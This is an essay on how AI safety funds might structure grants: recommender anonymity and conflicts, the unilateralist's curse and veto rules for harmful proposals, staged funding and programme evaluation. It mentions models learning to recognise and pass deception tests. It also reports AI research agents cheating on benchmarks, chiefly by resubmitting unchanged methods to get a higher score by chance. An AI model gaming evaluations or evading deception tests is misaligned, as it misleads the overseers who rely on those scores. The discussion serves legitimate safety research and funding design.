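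SFF lets recommenders remain anonymous. Three did in 2025, including one of the Freedom Track's three recommenders, who together directed $14 million. Anonymity protects recommenders from lobbying and resentful applicants, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether they have ties to the people they funded. A fund could keep the names private and still publish, for each grant, how many recommenders supported it and whether any of them had worked with the applicant.

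The funder may have conflicts too. Shapira (2026), himself a recommender that year, describes Tallinn in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* as one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. Some SFF grantees test AI companies' models or campaign for laws that would restrict them. Letting others choose the grants reduces Tallinn's direct role in these decisions, but he decides how much to trust each recommender and can change the final amounts. His published priorities include speed limits on training and a global off switch for AI, which would do little to help an investor who wanted only to protect his shares.

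On Habryka's platform, evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, so one who directs $2 million earns $40,000. This could pay for the time that SFF's recommenders lack, but it also rewards evaluators for pleasing donors and for advising them to spend the money now, even when the applicants are weak. A fixed fee would avoid this.

### Duplicated and stranded grants

Grantmakers who act independently may pay for the same thing twice. SFF limits this by expecting Speculators to tell one another about their grants and by deducting each speculation grant from the amount the S-process later recommends. If the recommenders settle on $80,000 for an organisation that has already received a $50,000 speculation grant, it gets another $30,000. Regrantors and programme managers at different organisations have no shared record of their grants, so the applicant may be the only person who knows about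 all of them.

A project can also receive too little to be useful. In the example with Ruth and Omar, the theory project gets $100,000, which may achieve nothing if the project needs $150,000 to hire a mathematician. Turn-taking works well when each further dollar is worth a little less than the last, but a new project often has a minimum cost. The fund should ask applicants what that minimum is and either pay it or offer nothing.

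SFF's matching pledges could also leave unconventional projects short of money. SFF pays these grants only as other people donate, and applicants who accept them get a boost in the simulation. In 2025, $9.71 million of the recommended money (28%) was conditional in this way, including $1.39 million of the $1.61 million recommended for MIRI. An established organisation can probably find the other donors, but a project that only one recommender believed in might not be able to, so it would still depend on wider approval.

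The greatest danger is that a project's only supporter leaves. SFF changes its recommenders from round to round, and past funding doesn't guarantee more. The research group PIBBSS got 99% of its $1.01 million in 2025 from the Freedom Track. If that track's next recommenders have other interests, a group in this position has to find a new supporter or shrink. A panel's preferences change too, but rarely all at once. ARPA-E directors serve limited terms, which makes it harder for them to build a circle of favoured researchers but also means that projects outlasting a director's term lose their supporter.

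Separate recommenders don't protect grantees from the loss of a shared funder. In 2022, the FTX Future Fund gave budgets to more than 100 regrantors, and when it collapsed that November, grantees were left without money they had been promised. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, both have much of their wealth tied to AI. If AI companies lost most of their value, many recommenders could lose their budgets at once, however different their views.

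A fund that gives recommenders their own budgets should reserve some money for follow-up grants. When a recommender leaves, someone who played no part in the original decisions could review the unfinished projects that recommender funded and fund the best ones for another year. If no other recommender then backs a project, the extra year would at least give it time to apply elsewhere.

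## Proposals that could do harm and who may veto them

Golden tickets and personal budgets let one enthusiast fund a proposal that everyone else doubts. If the project simply fails, the fund loses the grant money. But an AI safety project can also leave the world worse off, so a fund that tolerates failure needs a separate rule for proposals that could do harm.

### Four routes to harm

Research meant to make AI safer can also make it more capable. Suppose a team proposes to train models to reason in clearer steps so that people can check the reasoning. If the training also helps models with long, difficult tasks, companies will adopt it for that reason, and more powerful systems will arrive sooner. Grants to organisations carry the same risk on a larger scale. In *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)*, one critic faulted Open Philanthropy for supporting OpenAI.

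Some results are dangerous to publish. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a team that synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox, and published its genome, although other researchers might have chosen not to. A hypothetical AI equivalent is a project that finds a cheap way to remove the safety training from freely downloadable models. Publishing the method would help developers protect their next models, but nobody could recall the copies already downloaded.

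A project can also give false assurance. If a team develops a test for deceptive models, and some models learn to recognise the test and behave well during it, a company might release a dangerous system because it passed. This harm is easy to miss because wide use of the test makes the grant look successful.

Finally, clumsy policy work can make later policy work harder. Asya Abergal, then head of EA Funds' Long-Term Future Fund, warned in the discussion under *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund* (2022) that a project might promote a harmful policy, turn AI safety into a partisan issue or make everyone who works on it look incompetent. It might also discourage better groups from starting, because they think someone is already doing the work. Ian David Moss replied that so many interests shape legislation that bad proposals rarely survive, and that incompetent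 advocates make little progress. Abergal agreed that most grants were very unlikely to lead to harmful policies or partisanship. But she thought that people who meet a policymaker leave an impression even if their proposal fails.

Ordinary ethics review isn't designed to catch any of this. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, point out that under American rules, university ethics boards are supposed to ignore the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. Public funders ask about a project's wider impact, but *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) notes that their criteria focus on benefits, so applicants have little reason to mention harm.

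### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose a project is harmful, and each of five well-meaning reviewers can fund it alone. If each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one does is 41%. With ten reviewers it is 65%.

AE Studio used the same formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, to argue for funding many neglected approaches, because more attempts raise the chance of at least one success. The chance of at least one dangerous mistake rises in the same way with the number of people who can act alone.

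*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several people can act, the person with the most optimistic estimate of the action's value decides, and that estimate is probably too high, even if no one is selfish or biased. In the same way, the winner of an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth.

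Their model also shows which harmful projects are most likely to get through. Each person's estimate is the project's true value plus a random error. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, the chance that at least one of five people thinks the project worthwhile is 58%. At a true value of −3, it is below 1%. So the curse mainly lets through projects whose harm is small compared with reviewers' errors. In AI safety those errors may be very large, so more harmful projects could get through too. If the errors were three times as large, a project worth −3 would also have a 58% chance of getting through.

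A reviewer can correct for the unilateralist's curse by treating other reviewers' refusals as evidence of harm. Suppose five independent reviewers are each right 75% of the time, and the project was as likely to be safe as harmful before review. If only one of them judges it safe, the chance that it is safe is one in 28. A golden ticket holder who wants to overrule four colleagues about harm therefore needs information they lack.

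The LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* argues that people who reason this way largely escape the curse, even if they can't consult one another. In one example, 15 people whose impressions are 75% accurate should each act on a favourable impression only about 15% of the time. The post also finds that a majority vote reduces mistakes much faster.

In eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including AI researchers and elected policymakers, Lewis and colleagues found that people usually acted alone too often. Some held back because they feared being solely responsible for a bad result, especially when few people could act and participants knew the stakes were high. Both conditions apply to AI safety grant-makers, so the curse may be weaker among them than the formula suggests.

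The unilateralist's curse also applies across funders. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy warned that a harmful project will eventually get funded if its proposers apply to enough funders. Suppose each funder requires a majority of five reviewers, each with a 10% chance of wrongly approving a harmful project. A single funder would approve the project only 0.9% of the time, but the chance that at least one of ten independent funders approves it is 8%. Having several funders protects good ideas from one funder's mistakes, but it also makes harmful projects more likely to be funded.

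### When any objector can veto

A fund could instead let any reviewer block a proposal. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse then works in the opposite direction, because the most pessimistic reviewer decides. They compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution that the others support.

The table compares four rules for five independent reviewers. Each reviewer has a 10% chance of misjudging an ordinary project, whether it is harmful or safe. The last column is for a safe but unconventional project, which each reviewer has a 30% chance of judging harmful.

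| Rule | Harmful project funded | Safe project blocked | Safe unconventional project blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approval is enough | 41% | 0.001% | 0.2% |
| Majority must approve | 0.9% | 0.9% | 16% |
| Two objections block | 0.05% | 8% | 47% |
| One objection blocks | 0.001% | 41% | 83% |

Letting a single objector veto a proposal would stop five in six of the safe unconventional projects the programme exists to fund. Requiring two objections would save 36 more of every 100 such projects and let through only about one more harmful project in 2,200.

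But these figures hold only if reviewers make errors independently. If a hazard is so technical that only one of the five reviewers can recognise it, a fund using the two-objection rule will ignore the only reviewer who is right. A fund therefore has to consider the reasons for an objection as well as the number of objectors.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* opposes deferring to the group at all. It argues that people who defied their contemporaries have done far more good than harm, and that conformity, punishment of dissent and the difficulty of finding better ideas already restrain such people enough. It says opponents of a project should describe a specific harm. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may favour mavericks, though they suspect people remember the successes better than the failures. They also think modern science rewards originality so much that it may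 no longer have much bias against acting alone.

Some people in AI safety distrust the argument for another reason. In the Facebook discussion, two commenters said that warnings about other people's harmful projects had concentrated decisions in a small group. One added that, in building the effective altruism movement, the people who most often gave such warnings had caused the most harm themselves.

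Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, offers a more useful test, which is whether another safeguard would catch the mistake. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later trials exist to detect them. Extra caution matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and Armstrong puts future AI in all three. A fund can still apply the test to each project. For example, a team can stop training a small model on its own computers if the results look dangerous, but it can't take back a published method for removing safety training.

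### How AI safety funders handle harm now

The ARM Fund tries to screen out grants with a high enough probability of large downside risks, but its published procedure has no separate score for harm. The lowest score a manager can give is −5, even if they expect a catastrophe, and high scores from enough colleagues can still raise the average above the threshold. The later legal checks are unlikely to catch the danger.

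Oliver Habryka, then a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, wrote in August 2022 that the fund generally supports a project if at least one manager is excited about it, and sets a high bar for other managers to veto it. For policy and biological risks, however, the fund usually rejects a proposal if the outside expert it consults has a negative view. That expert could therefore have more power than a manager to block the grant. Abergal said that policy experts disagreed surprisingly often about which projects were good, so the choice of expert made a big difference.

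The post's author feared that a fund that consulted many experts and let any of them veto a proposal would reject everything. Habryka thought this unlikely because the fund rarely consulted more than one or two, though he said it might consult more about policy grants. Moss said that at least three funders he knew about judged risks by general impression, without describing how the harm would happen or estimating its probability, and almost never considered the risk of doing nothing. Abergal replied that managers had limited time, and that the rejected projects she remembered hadn't offered large benefits.

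Under the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process, a recommender who thinks a project is harmful has to persuade the others not to fund it or hope that the funder adjusts the final amounts.

Funders could also warn one another. Kat Woods planned channels for this in Nonlinear's network, but commenters on the Facebook transcript raised practical problems. Criticism is often personal and may leak to the applicant. Grant-makers probably also stop investigating a proposal once it is clearly too weak to fund, often before learning whether it is harmful, so a list of rejections would mix dangerous proposals with mediocre ones. One commenter suggested that a trusted third party keep the list and connect any funder who asks about a proposal with those who rejected it.

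### Middle courses

A fund can let one enthusiast decide that a project is worth trying and have other people decide whether it is safe. Stanford University has tried a separate review of this kind for AI research. Applicants to one of its funding programmes describe their project's risks to society and how they will reduce them. After the programme chooses the proposals it wants to fund, at least two academics review each one for harm, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. The programme releases no money until the review is complete, but it makes the final decision itself.

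In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones to respond to its concerns, and eventually supported every one. Of the researchers on small projects who answered a survey, 58% said the review had influenced their design. Applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so Bernstein and colleagues began to require specific countermeasures.

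These results show that a harm review can change projects without blocking them, but not that it prevents harm. A panel that approves everything may be too reluctant to refuse. The panel's most common concerns were harm to minority groups, too narrow a range of people involved in the research, unrepresentative data, and dual use, meaning others could use the work to cause harm. A team can often reduce the first three by changing the project's design, but a project whose main result is dangerous may have no safer version.

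A veto is easier to control if it is separate from an ordinary no vote. In *The Superiority of Majority Rules with Veto Power*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016) show mathematically that majority voting with a veto can leave some people better off than the usual unanimity rules do, and no one worse off. Reviewers who only find a project weak can vote no and be outvoted, and keep the veto for projects they think are dangerous.

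Anyone who uses a veto should describe in writing who could be harmed, by what steps, and why nobody would stop it in time. A second reviewer would then assess the objection. If that person decided alone and was no more accurate than the others in the table, the fund would block 25% of safe unconventional projects instead of 83%, but it would fund 10% of harmful ones. Reading a specific objection should make the second reviewer more accurate than that. If the two still disagree and the possible harm is irreversible, a third person should decide before the fund pays anything.

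Attaching conditions to funding can save some projects from a veto, but the right condition depends on the danger. A team studying how to remove safety training could agree to show its method to developers first and publish only the general result. The same secrecy would be a mistake for a team developing a test of deceptive models, because outsiders need the details to find the test's flaws. That team should instead promise to publish every case in which the test fails. A group developing stress sensors for workplaces agreed to explain the design's privacy protections in all its papers, and Stanford's panel accepted that condition.

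Secrecy conditions are hard to enforce because any one team member can break them. If six people know a dangerous method and each has an independent 5% chance of revealing it, the chance that it gets out is 26%. It may be safer not to fund work involving the most dangerous information.

Applicants need a way to appeal, since even a careful objector can be wrong. Appeals are difficult when the objection was made in confidence. Abergal said that the Long-Term Future Fund had rejected some projects because of private information about the people involved, without telling them what it had heard. A fund could tell applicants the substance of an objection without naming its source, unless that would still reveal the source or spread dangerous information. In those cases, someone who took no part in the decision could examine the evidence on the applicant's behalf.

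A commenter on the Facebook transcript suggested that a randomly chosen panel of three screen projects for harm, with a second panel whenever the first splits two to one. Disputed projects would require many reviewers, because if 40% of qualified people think a project harmful, the first panel will split 72% of the time. A small field could use the panels only for appeals. It could also set a deadline for each appeal, perhaps four weeks, because an applicant who waits months for an answer may have to abandon the project anyway.

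## Paying in stages and testing whether the programme works

A fund can limit its losses on a doubtful project by paying in stages. It makes a small first grant, agrees with the researcher on an early test of the idea, and pays the rest only if the result is good enough. *Scientific Grant Funding* (Azoulay and Li, 2022) explains that venture capital firms routinely invest this way because a small first investment lets them take a risk and still drop a project that shows no promise.

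The Gates Foundation has used two stages in Grand Challenges Explorations, its programme for early ideas in global health. Phase I grants provided $100,000 over 18 months, and promising projects could then apply for Phase II. The foundation's *Grand Challenges Explorations Round 9 Grants Awarded* (2012) announced 94 Phase I grants and 15 Phase II awards of up to $1 million. The Phase II projects had started earlier, so these figures don't show what share of Phase I projects went on to receive Phase II funding.

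### Twenty first grants or eight full ones

Suppose each project costs $400,000, and the first $100,000 pays for an early test. With $3.2 million, a fund could fully support eight projects. It could instead spend $2 million on early tests of 20 projects and the remaining $1.2 million on completing four of them.

Suppose also that 10% of the projects would succeed with full funding. A useful test passes 80% of those and 13% of the others, so about four of the 20 pass. A useless test passes four at random.

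| | Eight full grants | 20 first grants, useful test | 20 first grants, useless test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects finished | 8 | About 4 | 4 |
| Expected successes | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Chance of at least one success | 57% | 81% | 34% |

The test doesn't have to be very accurate. In this example, staging produces more successes if a project that would succeed is more than 2.25 times as likely to pass as one that would fail.

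The best evidence on staging comes from grants to companies. NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy* describes a study of the US Small Business Innovation Research programme that used Department of Energy data. First awards, usually about $150,000, led to more patents and revenue and made firms more likely to survive and raise venture capital. Second awards of $1 million had almost no measurable effect.

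This doesn't mean continuation money is wasted. Almost 40% of the first-stage winners never applied for the second stage, and those who had raised venture capital were especially likely to drop out. The second stage also excluded firms that had changed their business strategy. An AI safety fund should let researchers change their plans after the first test, since one reason to run the test is to learn what to change.

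Small grants can also be useful by themselves. *Evaluating transformative research programmes* (Wagner and Alexander, 2013) assessed the US National Science Foundation's small grants for high-risk research. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the scheme made nearly 5,000 grants averaging about $54,000, and more than 10% of projects had links to transformative results. To judge whether that is high, a funder would need the same figure for ordinary grants.

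### When staging fails

Some projects have no cheap early test. After nine months, a team developing a mathematical theory of how AI systems acquire goals might have only a set of definitions. If the fund insists on a test anyway, it will probably reject good projects that start slowly. In the example above, a test that passes only 30% of the projects that would have succeeded leaves the fund with 0.6 expected successes, fewer than it would get from eight full grants. For projects like this, the fund needs to make fewer, larger grants from the start.

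Short grants also put researchers' jobs at risk. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) cites a survey in which longer grants made US professors more willing to take on risky projects, but only if they had long-term job security. A fund could offer researchers who lack that security a few months' salary if it stops their project after the first test.

Staging can also discourage the risks it is meant to allow. Researchers know that reviewers will judge the first grant's results, and NIH panels were less likely to renew grants that had funded risky research. Gross and Bergstrom give one explanation in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*. When a project produces no results, outsiders can't tell whether a gamble failed or the researcher didn't do the work. Rewarding visible results encourages effort, but it also pushes researchers towards safe projects.

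Suppose one grant holder in ten does no work, and the others succeed on 90% of safe projects and 30% of risky ones. When a project produces no result, the chance that its researcher did no work is 53% if the project was safe, but only 14% if it was risky. A panel that penalises both failures equally will mostly punish people who worked hard on something difficult.

Gross and Bergstrom assume that the people handing out rewards can't see effort. A fund with 20 grant holders can see it by asking for their code and experiment records. It should then make separate decisions about the project and the researcher. If someone ran the agreed test properly and the idea failed, the fund should stop the project and let that person apply for another first grant on equal terms.

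Carnehl and colleagues describe theoretical work that supports this approach. In one model, a funder that wants to encourage risky projects must tolerate early failure and reward long-term success. In another, where the funder can't verify an intermediate step, it is best to set a flexible first deadline and a strict second one.

They also explain when the prospect of further grants makes people work. Let *v* be the value of a grant to a researcher, *κ* the personal cost of doing the work, *λ* the chance of having another fundable idea in each period, and *r* the rate at which the researcher discounts the future. If the funder supports only people who have always done the work, the researcher has a reason to work when:

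*λ* ≥ *rκ* / (*v* − *κ*)

If a grant is worth twice the cost of the work, this simplifies to *λ* ≥ *r*. A researcher who discounts the future by 10% per period needs only a 10% chance of another good idea. One who expects AI to make the field unrecognisable within a few years might discount by 50%, so the promise of later grants would influence them much less.

### Whether AI agents can run the first test

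AI agents have made some first tests very cheap. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known faults in language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). The agents proposed training methods, tried them on small models and scored the results on public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Wen, Qiu and colleagues had earlier used agents to study how a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*.

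Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the processor, while Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day.

Part of the experiment resembled a first grant. The team collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop them. In each of 30 runs, the agents first implemented one of these ideas faithfully and measured how well it worked, then tried to improve it. These runs did about as well as runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

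The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which the researchers had proposed ideas, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score is also inflated because it was the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. Anthropic reports in its summary of the study that the agents closed 85% of the deception gap and humans closed 20%, but the human figure is an average over six proposals. Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at 20%.

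The main limit for a funder is that agents need something to measure. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They also say benchmarks are only proxies for how a model behaves in real use, and didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. New or rare faults may have no benchmark, and some may appear only when a system works for days. Agents could therefore test a new training method now, but they couldn't test the theory of goals until it made predictions.

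Agents also tend to use conventional methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used the same published technique. Two other agents, which could only pursue ideas that a language model judged novel, did as well or better on the benchmarks. In a broader simulated audit, the novel method did much better on one fault and worse on another. Agents that started from a human idea could abandon it for something better. A fund testing whether an applicant's idea works should not let agents do this, and it should let the applicant check the code before the test.

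The fund should also set the number of runs in advance. A monitoring system detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

Cheap tests could distort what a fund supports. If agents can test a training method for $1,000 and nobody can test a theory for less than $100,000, staff may gradually stop funding theory. Before running any tests, the fund should decide how much to spend on projects that can't be tested cheaply.

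### Why a programme's results are hard to measure

Suppose 2% of a fund's ordinary grants lead to a major advance, and it wants to know whether unconventional grants do so 5% of the time. The number of grants it needs in each group is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the fund an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For success rates of 2% and 5%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0671 / 0.0009, or about 585 grants in each group.

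No AI safety programme comes close to that. The Alignment Project made about 60 grants, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed 88 recommendations in 2025. A programme that made 60 grants a year and split them evenly between the groups would need almost 20 years.

Detecting a change in a more common outcome takes far fewer grants. For example, a fund needs about 40 grants in each group to detect a rise from 30% to 60% in the share of projects that pass an early test. But a project can pass its test and never matter, and a fund can raise the pass rate by agreeing to easier tests.

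Citation counts after two years are a poor measure of whether a programme works, because novel papers take longer than others to attract citations. People disagree about how AI becomes dangerous, so AI safety has no agreed measure of success. A fund should therefore report several measures separately instead of combining them.

### Designs that a small fund could use

The fairest comparison is between proposals that were almost equally likely to win. If a fund draws lots among proposals near its funding line, the winners and losers differ only by chance, and later differences between them show the effect of the funding. Azoulay and Li recommend that funders run randomised trials of their own practices. A fund that doesn't want to draw lots can still compare proposals just above and just below the line, as the Department of Energy study did.

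Both designs measure a grant's effect on borderline projects, which may differ from its effect on the favourites. Some rejected applicants will find money elsewhere. If half of them do, the difference between the groups shrinks by about half, and the fund needs roughly four times as many proposals to detect it.

Tracking rejected proposals is useful even without a draw. The fund can contact applicants after one and two years to ask whether they did the work, who paid for it and what they found. Azoulay and Li describe a study of an NIH fellowship in which applicants whom officials had funded despite low scores went on to win less research funding than applicants passed over despite higher scores. An AI safety fund could track golden tickets and vetoes in the same way. AI agents could also test a random sample of rejected proposals, if those proposals have measurable goals.

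Outsiders can compare results without knowing which programme paid for them. In Technopolis' *Evaluation of the ESRC Transformative Research Scheme*, senior academics compared work from a British social science funder's high-risk scheme with work from standard grants in this way. In a field as small as AI safety, judges may recognise the authors, so the fund should remove names and ask judges to say when they have guessed.

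Reviewers' forecasts are easy to score once a test is over. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. A reviewer who gave a project a 20% chance scores 0.04 if it fails and 0.64 if it succeeds. If four of 20 projects pass, a reviewer who forecast 20% for every project averages 0.16. Reviewers who average more than that are less accurate than the overall pass rate alone.

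The fund should publish failures too, except where the details are dangerous. In the example with 20 first grants, 16 projects stop early, and other researchers could waste months repeating them. Chen and colleagues had their agents write a short paper on each method, without results, and locked it before training began. The fund could ask its grant holders to do the same, so that nobody can redefine the goal after seeing the outcome.

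### A two-year plan for one fund

A fund with $3.2 million for unconventional projects could combine most of these designs. It would compare its 20 first grants with 20 conventional grants from its main budget.

| When | What the fund does | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Before choosing | Locks each proposal's test and the reviewers' forecasts | Provides a fixed standard for later |
| At the decision | Funds 15 proposals directly and draws five from the next ten | Creates five winners and five losers that differ only by chance |
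| Just after the decision | Has its ordinary reviewers score the 20 winners | Whether the main budget would have funded them anyway |
| Month 9 | Has an outsider check the tests, then continues about four projects | How many ideas survive and how good the forecasts were |
| Months 12 and 24 | Contacts rejected applicants | Whether the work went ahead without the fund |
| Month 24 | Has outsiders compare results blind and publishes everything | How the two kinds of grant compare so far |

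Evaluation on this scale needn't cost much. Five outsiders working 20 hours each at $150 an hour would cost $15,000, less than 0.5% of the reserved money.

For the blind comparison, judges could compare 20 pairs, each with one unconventional and one conventional project. If the two kinds were equally good, the judges would prefer the unconventional project in 15 or more pairs only about 2% of the time. But most high-risk projects can be expected to lose, even in a successful programme, because the programme's value comes from a few of them. The judges should therefore also pick the best three of the 40 projects. If all three were unconventional, that would be encouraging, though it would happen by luck about 12% of the time.

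After two years, the fund would know whether it had found enough proposals worth funding, whether its ordinary reviewers would have rejected them, and whether its forecasts were useful. It would not know whether it had produced more major advances, because the four continued projects might still be running, and five winners and five losers are too few to show what a grant achieves.

The funder should write down beforehand which results would lead it to change or close the programme. For example, it might close the programme if ordinary reviewers would have funded 15 of the 20 winners, or replace its reviewers if their forecasts were less accurate than predicting the overall pass rate for every project. It should also use the same forms as other funders so that their results can be combined. Five funds each making 20 unconventional grants a year would reach 585 in about six years, provided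 they also kept records on as many conventional ones.
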